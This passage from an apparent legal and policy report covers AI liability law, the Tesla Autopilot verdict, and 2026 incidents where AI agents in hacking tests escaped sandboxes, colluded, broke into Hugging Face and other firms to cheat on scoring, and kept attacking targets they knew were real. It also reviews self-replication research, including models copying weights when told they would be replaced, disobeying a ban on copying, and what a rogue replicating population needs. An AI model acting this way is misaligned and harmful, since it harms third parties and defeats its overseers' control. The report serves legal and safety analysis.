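The section expressly preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault. It also creates no new ground for suing, so the claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong.

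If the dentist sued in California, the travel agency could not defend itself by saying that the agent had decided on its own to enter her server. Section 1714.46 stops a defendant from treating the machine as an independent wrongdoer whose decision breaks the link between the company and the harm. Air Canada tried a similar defense and lost even though no statute barred it, so the section may mostly confirm what judges would have decided. The travel agency could still argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent doing such a thing, and that the developer had kept quiet about its test results. Those would probably have been its best arguments even without the statute.

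### Software as a defective product

Under product liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes this strict liability, but only where the AI is part of a physical product. Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that AI supplied purely as software is unlikely to count as "goods". A patient could claim under the Act if a surgical robot's software injured her, but probably not if a program on a website recommended a dangerous dose. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, has said it intends to review this rule.

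The European Union has already changed its product liability law. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product. According to Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024), this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Information as such is not a product. In Vos's summary, the European Law Institute sees three routes to liability for a digital offering. The offering may be software itself, a service that depends on defective software in the background, or part of another product, such as an app. Vos expects these distinctions to cause difficulty and even confusion.

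A claimant against an AI company usually lacks the evidence, so the directive changes the rules of proof. Somebody who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then make certain presumptions, which the company can rebut:

| What the claimant can show | What the court presumes |
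|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and damage of this kind is typical of the defect | The defect caused the damage |
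| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption matters most for AI. Suppose an AI system controlling a home boiler lets it overheat and start a fire, and the company's records are millions of numbers that no expert can interpret. The owner has to show that a defect probably existed or probably caused the fire, and the company then has to disprove it. She doesn't have to explain which number was wrong.

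She may also be able to sue several parties. The directive covers the manufacturer, the maker of a defective component and anyone who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative. Distributors and online platforms can be liable in some circumstances. If two of these parties are liable for the same damage, she can recover the whole amount from either and leave them to divide it.

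One change identified in Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) is that manufacturers remain responsible for defects introduced by updates they control. They also cannot limit their liability to an injured person by contract. But they are generally not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence resembles the OECD's "state of the art" qualification, and developers of new AI systems will probably rely on it often.

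The directive would not help the furniture maker or the dentist. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes the furniture maker. The directive covers the destruction of data, but not of data used for professional purposes, which excludes the dentist's X-rays. If the same agent had deleted family photographs from the computer of the dentist's retired neighbour, he could claim the cost of restoring them.

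The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write them into national law. Because a directive is an instruction to governments, an injured person in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot rely on it against a private company. National judges should still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

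In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped more of the people outside these rules. In claims based on fault, it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal, so a business harmed by another firm's software still depends on the ordinary rules of each member state.

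### How a jury divided the blame for a crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the company 33% responsible, as Particle.news' *Judge Upholds $243 Million Verdict Finding Tesla Partly Liable* reports. The jury attributed the rest to McGee and accepted that the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive.

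Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for the Benavides estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The total loss can be worked out from the percentage:

(19.5 + 23.1) ÷ 0.33 ≈ $129 million

Florida law generally makes each defendant pay only for its own percentage of the fault, so Tesla, with a third of the blame, owed $42.6 million of the victims' loss. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. This brought Tesla's total to $242.6 million, nearly twice the victims' entire loss.

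Under the EU directive, a third party's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a European court had found the same defect and the same loss, Tesla would have owed all $129 million and could have tried to recover part of it from McGee. But a European court would probably have awarded much less overall, and few European countries allow punitive damages on this scale.

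Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that it contradicted basic Florida law and that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury (Electrek, *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*, 2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial.

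The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending in the federal appeals court for the region and records a brief that the Chamber and its allies filed on 9 July 2026. They object to the size of the punitive award and to a duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. Tesla also argues that a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its share of the compensation. That would reduce them to about $128 million and the whole judgment to about $170 million.

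Jurors assign percentages such as Tesla's 33% by comparing how badly each party behaved, without a formula. The measures of causal responsibility described earlier would not have produced that figure, because the crash would have been avoided if McGee had watched the road or, in the jury's view, if Tesla had designed Autopilot differently. Another jury might have chosen 15% or 50%, so the verdict is better evidence that a manufacturer can share the blame with an inattentive driver than of how large its share should be.

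### Naming the responsible company in advance

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns some responsibility before any accident happens. A car cannot be authorised as self-driving in Great Britain unless a company accepts responsibility for how the car drives. This company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. Regulators can fine it, order it to correct a fault or suspend the car's authorisation.

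While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. The user-in-charge must still take over when the car gives proper notice, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. For vehicles that carry only passengers, a licensed operator is responsible for oversight.

Victims claim compensation under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer pays for injuries that a self-driving car causes and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian doesn't need to prove negligence or find a defect in the software. The insurer has the lawyers and data to dispute fault with the manufacturer.

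These laws depend on a sharp distinction between a car that drives itself and one that assists a driver. McGee's Tesla only assisted him, so he would still have counted as the driver. A prototype with a safety operator, like the Uber car in Arizona, would also have lacked the necessary authorisation. Much of the public confusion about automated driving concerns cars that don't legally count as self-driving, and the Act does little for their drivers beyond restricting how companies may describe such cars. The main scheme is not yet in force. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

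A register of AI agents and their insurers could likewise name an authorised company for each agent. Cars are easier to regulate, though, because they already have number plates, compulsory insurance and an authority that can keep them off the road. A regulator can also describe fairly well what safe driving looks like. Safe behaviour is harder to describe for an agent, which may do tasks as different as collecting hotel prices and rewriting a company's accounts on the same day.

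### Whether existing law is enough

The taskforce concludes that English law can deal with AI without new principles. A project committee of the British Columbia Law Institute similarly rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new law of civil wrongs. Their best argument is that judges extended old rules to railways, factories and asbestos, and can adjust those rules case by case while legislators are still guessing what AI systems will do.

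MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* reports that a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against harm from AI assistants. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, wants it to be easier to prove what caused an AI harm and who should pay, but CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026) quotes him as welcoming the taskforce's work.

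Part of the disagreement is about what "enough" means. The law can be clear on every question and still leave victims unpaid, because sometimes nobody is liable. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the statement, told the Law Gazette that his team had deliberately expressed no opinion on what the law should be. The statement is therefore good evidence that English judges would know how to decide the dentist's case, but much weaker evidence that the result would be fair.

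Lavy also described questions raised in the consultation about "liability gaps". One concerns harm that follows from a reasonable decision to use AI, and he noted that strict liability doesn't cover pure software. Another is the difficulty of proving causation. He considers the gap more theoretical than real, because somebody always decided to use the system and courts have dealt with hard causation questions before.

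That is persuasive for causation but less so for harm caused without negligence. If the agency had tested its agent thoroughly, restricted its access and watched it closely, and the agent had still got into the dentist's server in a way nobody could have foreseen, the dentist would bear the loss under English law. Of everyone involved, she had the least to do with the decision to use an agent, and she gained nothing from it.

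The cost of a lawsuit can also stop people and companies from recovering their losses. Suppose the furniture maker has a 40% chance of recovering its $48,000. Its claim is worth 0.4 × $48,000 = $19,200 on average. If lawyers and an AI expert would cost $30,000, a sensible company will not sue, even though the law may be on its side. Moffatt could afford to claim because the tribunal charged $125 and a screenshot proved most of the case.

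Existing law seems adequate when a business misleads a customer, a machine physically injures someone, or a loss follows from obvious carelessness. It is weakest when software used by a careful firm causes a loss to a stranger. Strict liability for deployers would protect that stranger, and the deployer could insure against it and seek a contribution from the developer. The British Columbia committee rejected strict liability as the only solution, perhaps partly because it makes careful and careless firms pay alike. A legislature could meet some of that objection by limiting the rule to cases where an agent enters or alters a stranger's computer. Few honest businesses need their agents to do that, and insurers could price the risk, except for harms too large for any insurer or company to cover.

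## Who answered for the AI intrusions of 2026

The dentist's case is invented, but from July 2026 several AI companies disclosed real cases in which their agents had broken into other organisations' computers without being told to attack those organisations. Most of the known break-ins happened while a company or its testing partner was measuring how well a model could hack. In each case, we can ask who caused the harm, who explained it, who paid for it and who was penalised.

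### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and login credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company did not yet know which model was behind the attack, but it had called in forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

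Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models. It had been testing their hacking ability with the usual safeguards reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and went to Hugging Face for material that would help them cheat on the test.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that agents working on those tasks caused much of the trouble. These agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded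 four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and a few accounts on other services.

Three outside investigators published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on the same day. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, because they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI says its scorer did not check for cheating, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved the agents' results.

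OpenAI had trained the models, run them and set the task, which made it developer, deployer and user at once. Responsibility was still unclear inside the company. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and using the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, made repairs and restarted the tests. The people leading that response did not know how significant the first team's observations were.

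The outside investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, including these decisions. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals. The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did, but relies mostly on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and when.

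### Tests run with Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search the records of its own hacking tests. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all such tests that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. It notified the victims on 27 July and published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. The account dates the earliest incident to April. By publication, Anthropic had been in contact with two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

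Irregular, a startup that tests AI models for several large developers, had built the tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. In one case, a model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic later said that this model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, much as the travel agency's agent did on the dentist's server.

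A second model, Claude Mythos 5, published a harmful software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. The third model broke into a company with no connection to the exercise, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in its first search. The company found it in August while assembling records for METR, which has agreed to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

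Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. After further study, it said it had relied too much on Claude's statements. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the targets were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. While the first explanation mainly implicates the people who set up the test, the second also implicates those who trained the model.

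Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, which Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes to a configuration error. Meta did not name the company, but Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the model changed the victim's internal systems. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test by Irregular, according to a report quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). OpenAI also blamed Irregular for an incident separate from the one at Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*.

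Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, after its customers had published theirs. Irregular says its engineers gave a fictional target a name without noticing that it matched a real website's. Models from several developers then attacked that website. One small company may therefore have suffered break-ins by competing AI firms' models because of the same mistake. If the damage overlapped, the small company would have trouble showing how much each firm owed it.

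The Record criticised the post for adding nothing to earlier disclosures and for omitting the number of incidents. Irregular also wrote that the case revealed nothing notable about any particular model. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that some of its models carried on after seeing evidence that a target was real, while another stopped.

### Government websites and a software registry

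Some of the targets were public bodies. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) mentions that AI agents targeted an Australian government website containing health information. The incident at the site, a portal for Medicare statistics, happened in June but became public only in September. The law firm also cites reports of attempted break-ins at the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

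It is less certain who caused the May attack on RubyGems, a registry of free software. The registry had to pause new sign-ups after somebody uploaded hundreds of packages. Independent researchers later linked these to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained "oai". The names are weak evidence because anybody could have chosen them. This is one of the problems that signed identifiers for agents are meant to solve. OpenAI has said it is investigating.

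### The four questions

The table gives the public record for the main cases. The first column of answers is about causes and does not imply blame.

| Case | Who caused it | Who explained it | Who paid | Who was penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents, in OpenAI's own test | Hugging Face and OpenAI, with outside investigators covering one week in detail | **Empty** | **Empty** |
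| Anthropic's four incidents | Claude models, in tests that Irregular had left connected to the internet | Anthropic and Irregular, with METR's investigation to follow | **Empty** | **Empty** |
| Meta | A Meta model, in an Irregular test | Meta, briefly | **Empty** | **Empty** |
| Google | A Gemini model, in an Irregular test | Google and Irregular, in part | **Empty** | **Empty** |
| Australian health statistics site | AI agents | **Mostly empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** |

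An empty cell under "Who paid" means no company has announced compensation. A private settlement is possible, especially with unnamed victims. OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate and gave it access to models for defensive work, which has some value. But Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in specialists because of a test it had no part in.

The companies did better at explaining than at paying, probably because explaining cost less and also helped their reputations. They have so far met half of the requirement in the earlier definition of an answerable party.

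### Why prosecutors have to prove intent

The police would probably investigate a person who broke into 41 of another company's servers. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Some of its offences cover damage that the intruder caused recklessly, or even damage caused without intent or recklessness, but the access must still be intentional.

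A company has no mind, so prosecutors normally have to show what somebody at the company intended. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face. The agents pursued that aim for days, but they are not legal persons. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*, thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company that made it. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, doubts that courts are ready to find intent in something that is not human.

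Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, does not expect a criminal case to succeed either. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he says a company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. American criminal law often defines recklessness less strictly, as consciously ignoring a large and unjustified risk, even if the harm is far from certain. OpenAI's missed warnings would matter much more under this second definition, provided that the people who ignored them understood the risk.

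Other lawyers think a prosecution is more possible. Michael Zweiback, who once led a federal cybercrime section in Los Angeles, says the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. The department would have to decide whether to make an example of that company. FBI Director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes, a description that fits none of the companies in the table.

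The best-known lawsuit about AI agents under the same Act does not remove this obstacle, because it concerns who can authorise access. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over the agent in its Comet web browser, which can shop on Amazon for a customer. Amazon argues that it never authorised the agent to enter customers' accounts, while Perplexity argues that the customer's permission is enough. A federal appeals court issued a decision in the case in August 2026. Perplexity built its agent to log in to Amazon, and customers asked it to do so. At Hugging Face, the access was clearly unauthorised, but no human intended it. A rule about whose permission counts does not help a court decide whether OpenAI intended something that it had not foreseen.

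### Why negligence is the likelier route

A negligence claim does not require intent, and a civil claimant has a lower burden of proof than a prosecutor. Hugging Face would need to show that OpenAI had been careless and that this kind of harm was foreseeable. In California, the law would also stop OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a complete defence.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but the law treats a break-in by an agent very differently. Tokson says some people would prefer strict liability for an agent that escapes and does damage, while others would first ask whether the company could have prevented it.

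Each incident makes foreseeability easier to prove. Calo thinks OpenAI could have relied on the lack of precedent in a lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion, but that later defendants will not be able to. He is probably right about later defendants, because since 21 July no large AI developer can plausibly say it did not know that agents had left a test and attacked a third party.

Most of the cases in the table happened before that date, though, and the companies knew different things. Anthropic and Irregular could say they thought the tests were closed and had seen no sign otherwise. The victim's lawyer would reply that neither had checked the connection carefully or read enough of the logs, which Anthropic more or less concedes. OpenAI has a weaker excuse because its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission six weeks before the attack. A court would probably not require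 OpenAI to have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

A known rate of break-ins also makes the next one foreseeable, as with the travel agency's agent. Anthropic's first review found that six of 141,006 test runs had led to attacks on real organisations:

141,006 ÷ 6 ≈ 23,500

At a rate of one break-in per 23,500 runs, a company running 100,000 tests under the same conditions should expect about four. The rate applies only to those models and badly configured tests, and would fall sharply if the testers closed the connection.

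A negligence case needs more than foreseeable harm. The victims mostly lost data, staff time and money, and American and English courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's negligence. Someone also has to sue, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said on 31 July that his company would not take legal action "at this time", though he said companies should be accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks. He had already said that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

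His decision makes commercial sense because Hugging Face was working closely with OpenAI on the investigation, and a lawsuit would have put both companies' security failures in front of a jury. But a settlement or a decision not to sue creates no precedent, so the next victim will have almost as little case law to rely on as Hugging Face did. A smaller business with less to offer OpenAI might not get the same cooperation.

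### The companies' defence

The companies disclosed much of this voluntarily. Two of Anthropic's victims did not know about the break-ins until the company contacted them, and Anthropic found the incidents only because it searched for them. Punishing every break-in heavily would give the next company a reason not to search. Anthropic also published evidence that contradicted its own first explanation, which few companies would do during a lawsuit.

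When disclosure is voluntary, the company decides how much to tell. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026), an NPR reporter described Meta's statement as "very brief and vague". METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A duty to report would also stop a company from avoiding bad publicity by keeping quiet about its incidents while its competitors disclosed theirs.

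A second defence is that these were safety tests. Testers have to switch off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse to find out what a criminal could do with it. Irregular adds that real attackers use the internet, so a test without internet access can be unrealistic. These are good reasons to run the tests, but they also make trouble more likely, since a model told to hack with its safeguards reduced is more likely to hack something than one writing a sales report. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares the situation to that of a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting anybody hurt but knowing what a tiger might do.

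The comparison fits the Irregular cases better than the Hugging Face one. OpenAI had locked the cage, in that its test had no direct internet access, but the agents found a way out. If OpenAI was at fault, it was for carrying on after some agents had already been seen outside.

The developers that used Irregular also point to its misconfiguration. An American company does not usually have to pay for an independent contractor's carelessness, although courts make an exception for unusually dangerous work. A victim would argue that hacking tests on powerful models belong in that exception. Anthropic did not rely heavily on this defence. It said that both firms could have prevented the incidents and that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That promise concerns future tests and does not admit legal liability. Other developers would be wise to make the same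 promise, because they choose the partner, supply the model and decide which safeguards to remove.

### Inquiries

Government investigators can obtain information that the companies have not published. In August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened a congressional investigation. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that the agency was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. No penalty from any of these inquiries has been made public.

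On the same day, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that agents work too fast and produce too much for people to supervise in detail, so companies use other AI systems to watch them. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter asked for more disclosure of incidents and of how well safeguards work. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, dismissed the companies' voluntary safety pledge to the White House as unenforceable. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

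### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The next day, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced a bill that would reduce the problem of intent. The AI Agent Accountability Act has separate rules for developers and for operators (roughly this report's "deployers" and "users"), according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

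An operator would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop either of them.

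The rule for developers depends on whether a developer knew its models could hack and whether its safeguards were reasonable, which are both easier to decide than whether anybody meant to break in. OpenAI plainly knew that its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they did so. A court would therefore have to decide only whether its safeguards were reasonable. The warnings in May and June and the test's lack of a direct internet connection would be important evidence.

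The rule for operators is harder to apply because a court would have to decide whether an agent can be reckless. Anthropic uses the word for Claude's behaviour, but only to mean that the model was willing to do harmful things to finish a task. Hawley proposes a more workable version in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, where he says users should be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". Under that reading, the clerk who asked for hotel prices would probably not be liable, but the travel agency might be if it had ignored a warning.

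The bill could discourage developers from testing their models for hacking ability, because learning what a model can do creates a duty to provide safeguards. A developer that ran no tests could claim not to have known. The phrase "had reason to know" should rule out most such claims, since by late 2026 every developer of a powerful agent has reason to suspect that the agent can hack. A small firm that adapts somebody else's model might still have a believable excuse.

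Murphy wants company leaders to face prison for the damage, which goes further than most liability proposals. Prison would be a harsh punishment for failing to provide reasonable safeguards while nobody agrees on what those are. Civil liability is easier to defend because it compensates the victim and does not label anyone a criminal.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Hawley disagrees with much of his party on the subject, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, told lawmakers that he opposed the "liability exemption" he said the AI companies were asking for. According to Dickinson Wright, the bill had not passed by early November.

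Even if the bill passes, contracts may move some of the cost back to the companies that use AI agents. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's new commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term could leave a travel agency with little chance of recovering what it paid the dentist, even when the fault was in the model.

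## What self-replication requires and what tests have shown

The models behind the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could switch the agents off. It could not have done so if the agents had copied their weights to computers outside its control and kept working from there. Researchers have been testing how close AI systems are to doing this since at least 2023. Several systems have copied a working model onto another computer without human help, and some of those copies made further copies. These tests all took place on computers that researchers had prepared, usually with some of the hardest obstacles removed.

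### What a population of copies needs

An administrator can delete a single unwanted copy once it is found on a server. A self-sustaining population of copies is much harder to remove, but it has to meet four conditions.

The copies need the model weights. The travel agency's agent sends its requests to a model on the developer's computers, so it could copy its instructions and tools but not the model. Every copy would stop working if the developer closed the account. An agent built on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, could copy the model too, and its copies wouldn't depend on a developer's account.

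They also need machines with enough memory and speed. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are expensive chips found mostly in data centres.

The copies have to pay for these machines or hijack them. Suppose a suitable machine rents for $48 a day. A copy that earns $40 a day, honestly or by fraud, will run out of money. One that earns $60 a day saves $12 a day, so after four days it can rent a machine for a second copy for one day. A hijacked machine costs the copy nothing, but the owner may notice that it has become slow.

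Finally, the copies have to survive attempts to remove them. Owners clean their computers, cloud companies close suspicious accounts, and police seize servers. A population of copies lasts only if new ones appear at least as fast as people delete old ones.

METR described this danger in a 2024 threat model called "rogue replication". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a distinct class of threat in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench, a set of tests for similar abilities. The tests cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's computers, setting up a model on new machines and staying there. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded more than half the time on 15 of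 the 20 groups of tasks, with ten attempts at each.

Ten attempts make a big difference. A model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten with a probability of

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

RepliBench also scored each task separately, but a real replicator must complete all of them in sequence. With one attempt at each of four stages, this model's chance of finishing would be 0.07⁴, or about one in 42,000. With ten attempts at each, it would be 0.52⁴, or about 7%. So separate scores are a poor guide to the whole process unless we know how many times an agent can fail before somebody notices.

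The institute has since reported that success rates on its replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tests measure separate tasks, so it is still unclear whether a model could complete the whole sequence.

A model may also be able to copy itself without being inclined to. It may make a copy because somebody told it to, or unprompted while pursuing some other goal. Neither result shows that the copies could survive on the open internet, where the machines' owners would want to regain control of them.

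### Copying on instruction

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first widely noticed result in December 2024. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, they tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. The Llama model produced a separate working copy in five of its ten trials, and the Qwen model did so in nine of ten.

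The researchers had given each model software that let it run commands on the computer, and had told it to copy itself. BGR found it unsurprising that an AI can do what it's told. But the models also solved some problems that nobody had prepared them for. When files were missing or another program interfered, they repaired the fault, stopped the other program or restarted the machine.

A few months later, the same group tested far more models and reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves. Each system had ten trials and was told the goal but not how to reach it. A trial counted as a success only if the new copy ran separately from the original, did everything the original did and answered requests. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a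 model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently reported that their own models could complete only a few of the important sub-tasks. Pan and colleagues thought this too optimistic, because their systems had copied themselves even though the best of their models ranked well below the companies' models in public rankings. But the Fudan tests were easier. The systems ran on open-weight models whose files were already at hand, and each copied itself onto a device it had access to, so they did not have to steal weights, find a target or pay for anything.

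A system administrator does similar work when she installs a program on a second company computer. The Fudan studies are good evidence that models could handle the installation by early 2025, but they provide no evidence about the other conditions.

### Copying that nobody requested

Pan and colleagues also describe cases in which a system copied itself without explicit instructions. While doing an unrelated task, the system found signs that people planned to shut it down, so it copied itself to keep pursuing its long-term goal. In another 2024 experiment, which Air and colleagues cite, Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server when told they would be replaced. The researchers set up the threat in both studies, which makes the behaviour less worrying than if it had appeared in ordinary office work. But companies do replace their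 models, and an agent that reads staff email could learn of a planned replacement.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models for unrequested copying in more ordinary work, using two kinds of task. In one, an agent ran an online service and had to keep its response time below 50 milliseconds as demand rose and fell. It could start more copies of itself on a cluster, a group of computers managed together, and close them when demand dropped. The instructions did not mention copying. Each model had ten trials.

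Claude Sonnet 4 solved the problem every time with an average of two new copies. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters also solved it every time, but it averaged 6.6 new copies and made more than it needed in all ten trials. Zhang and colleagues report that more than half of the models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled copying. Models that reasoned step by step before acting were somewhat less prone to this. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters made too many copies in 50% of trials with reasoning on and 70% with it off.

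The researchers then forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources, but the service still had to stay fast. OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in 20% of trials, down from 90%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made none. Claude Sonnet 4, which had shown restraint earlier, made copies in every trial despite the ban, and Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters did so in 90%.

The comparison with escape is weak, because managing the number of copies was part of the agents' job and every copy stayed inside the cluster. Qwen2.5 made more copies than it needed, but its operators could still have shut down the extra ones. The disobeyed ban is more troubling because it suggests that an instruction alone won't reliably stop an agent from copying itself when copying helps with its task.

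### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research added the step the Fudan tests had left out. Each run used two machines. One held the agent and a model's files, and the other ran a web application with a security weakness the researchers had planted. A single prompt told the agent to break into the second machine and set up a full working copy of the model there. A run succeeded if that copy answered requests.

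Some models refused to take part. The published success rates exclude those runs, but the last column of this table includes them.

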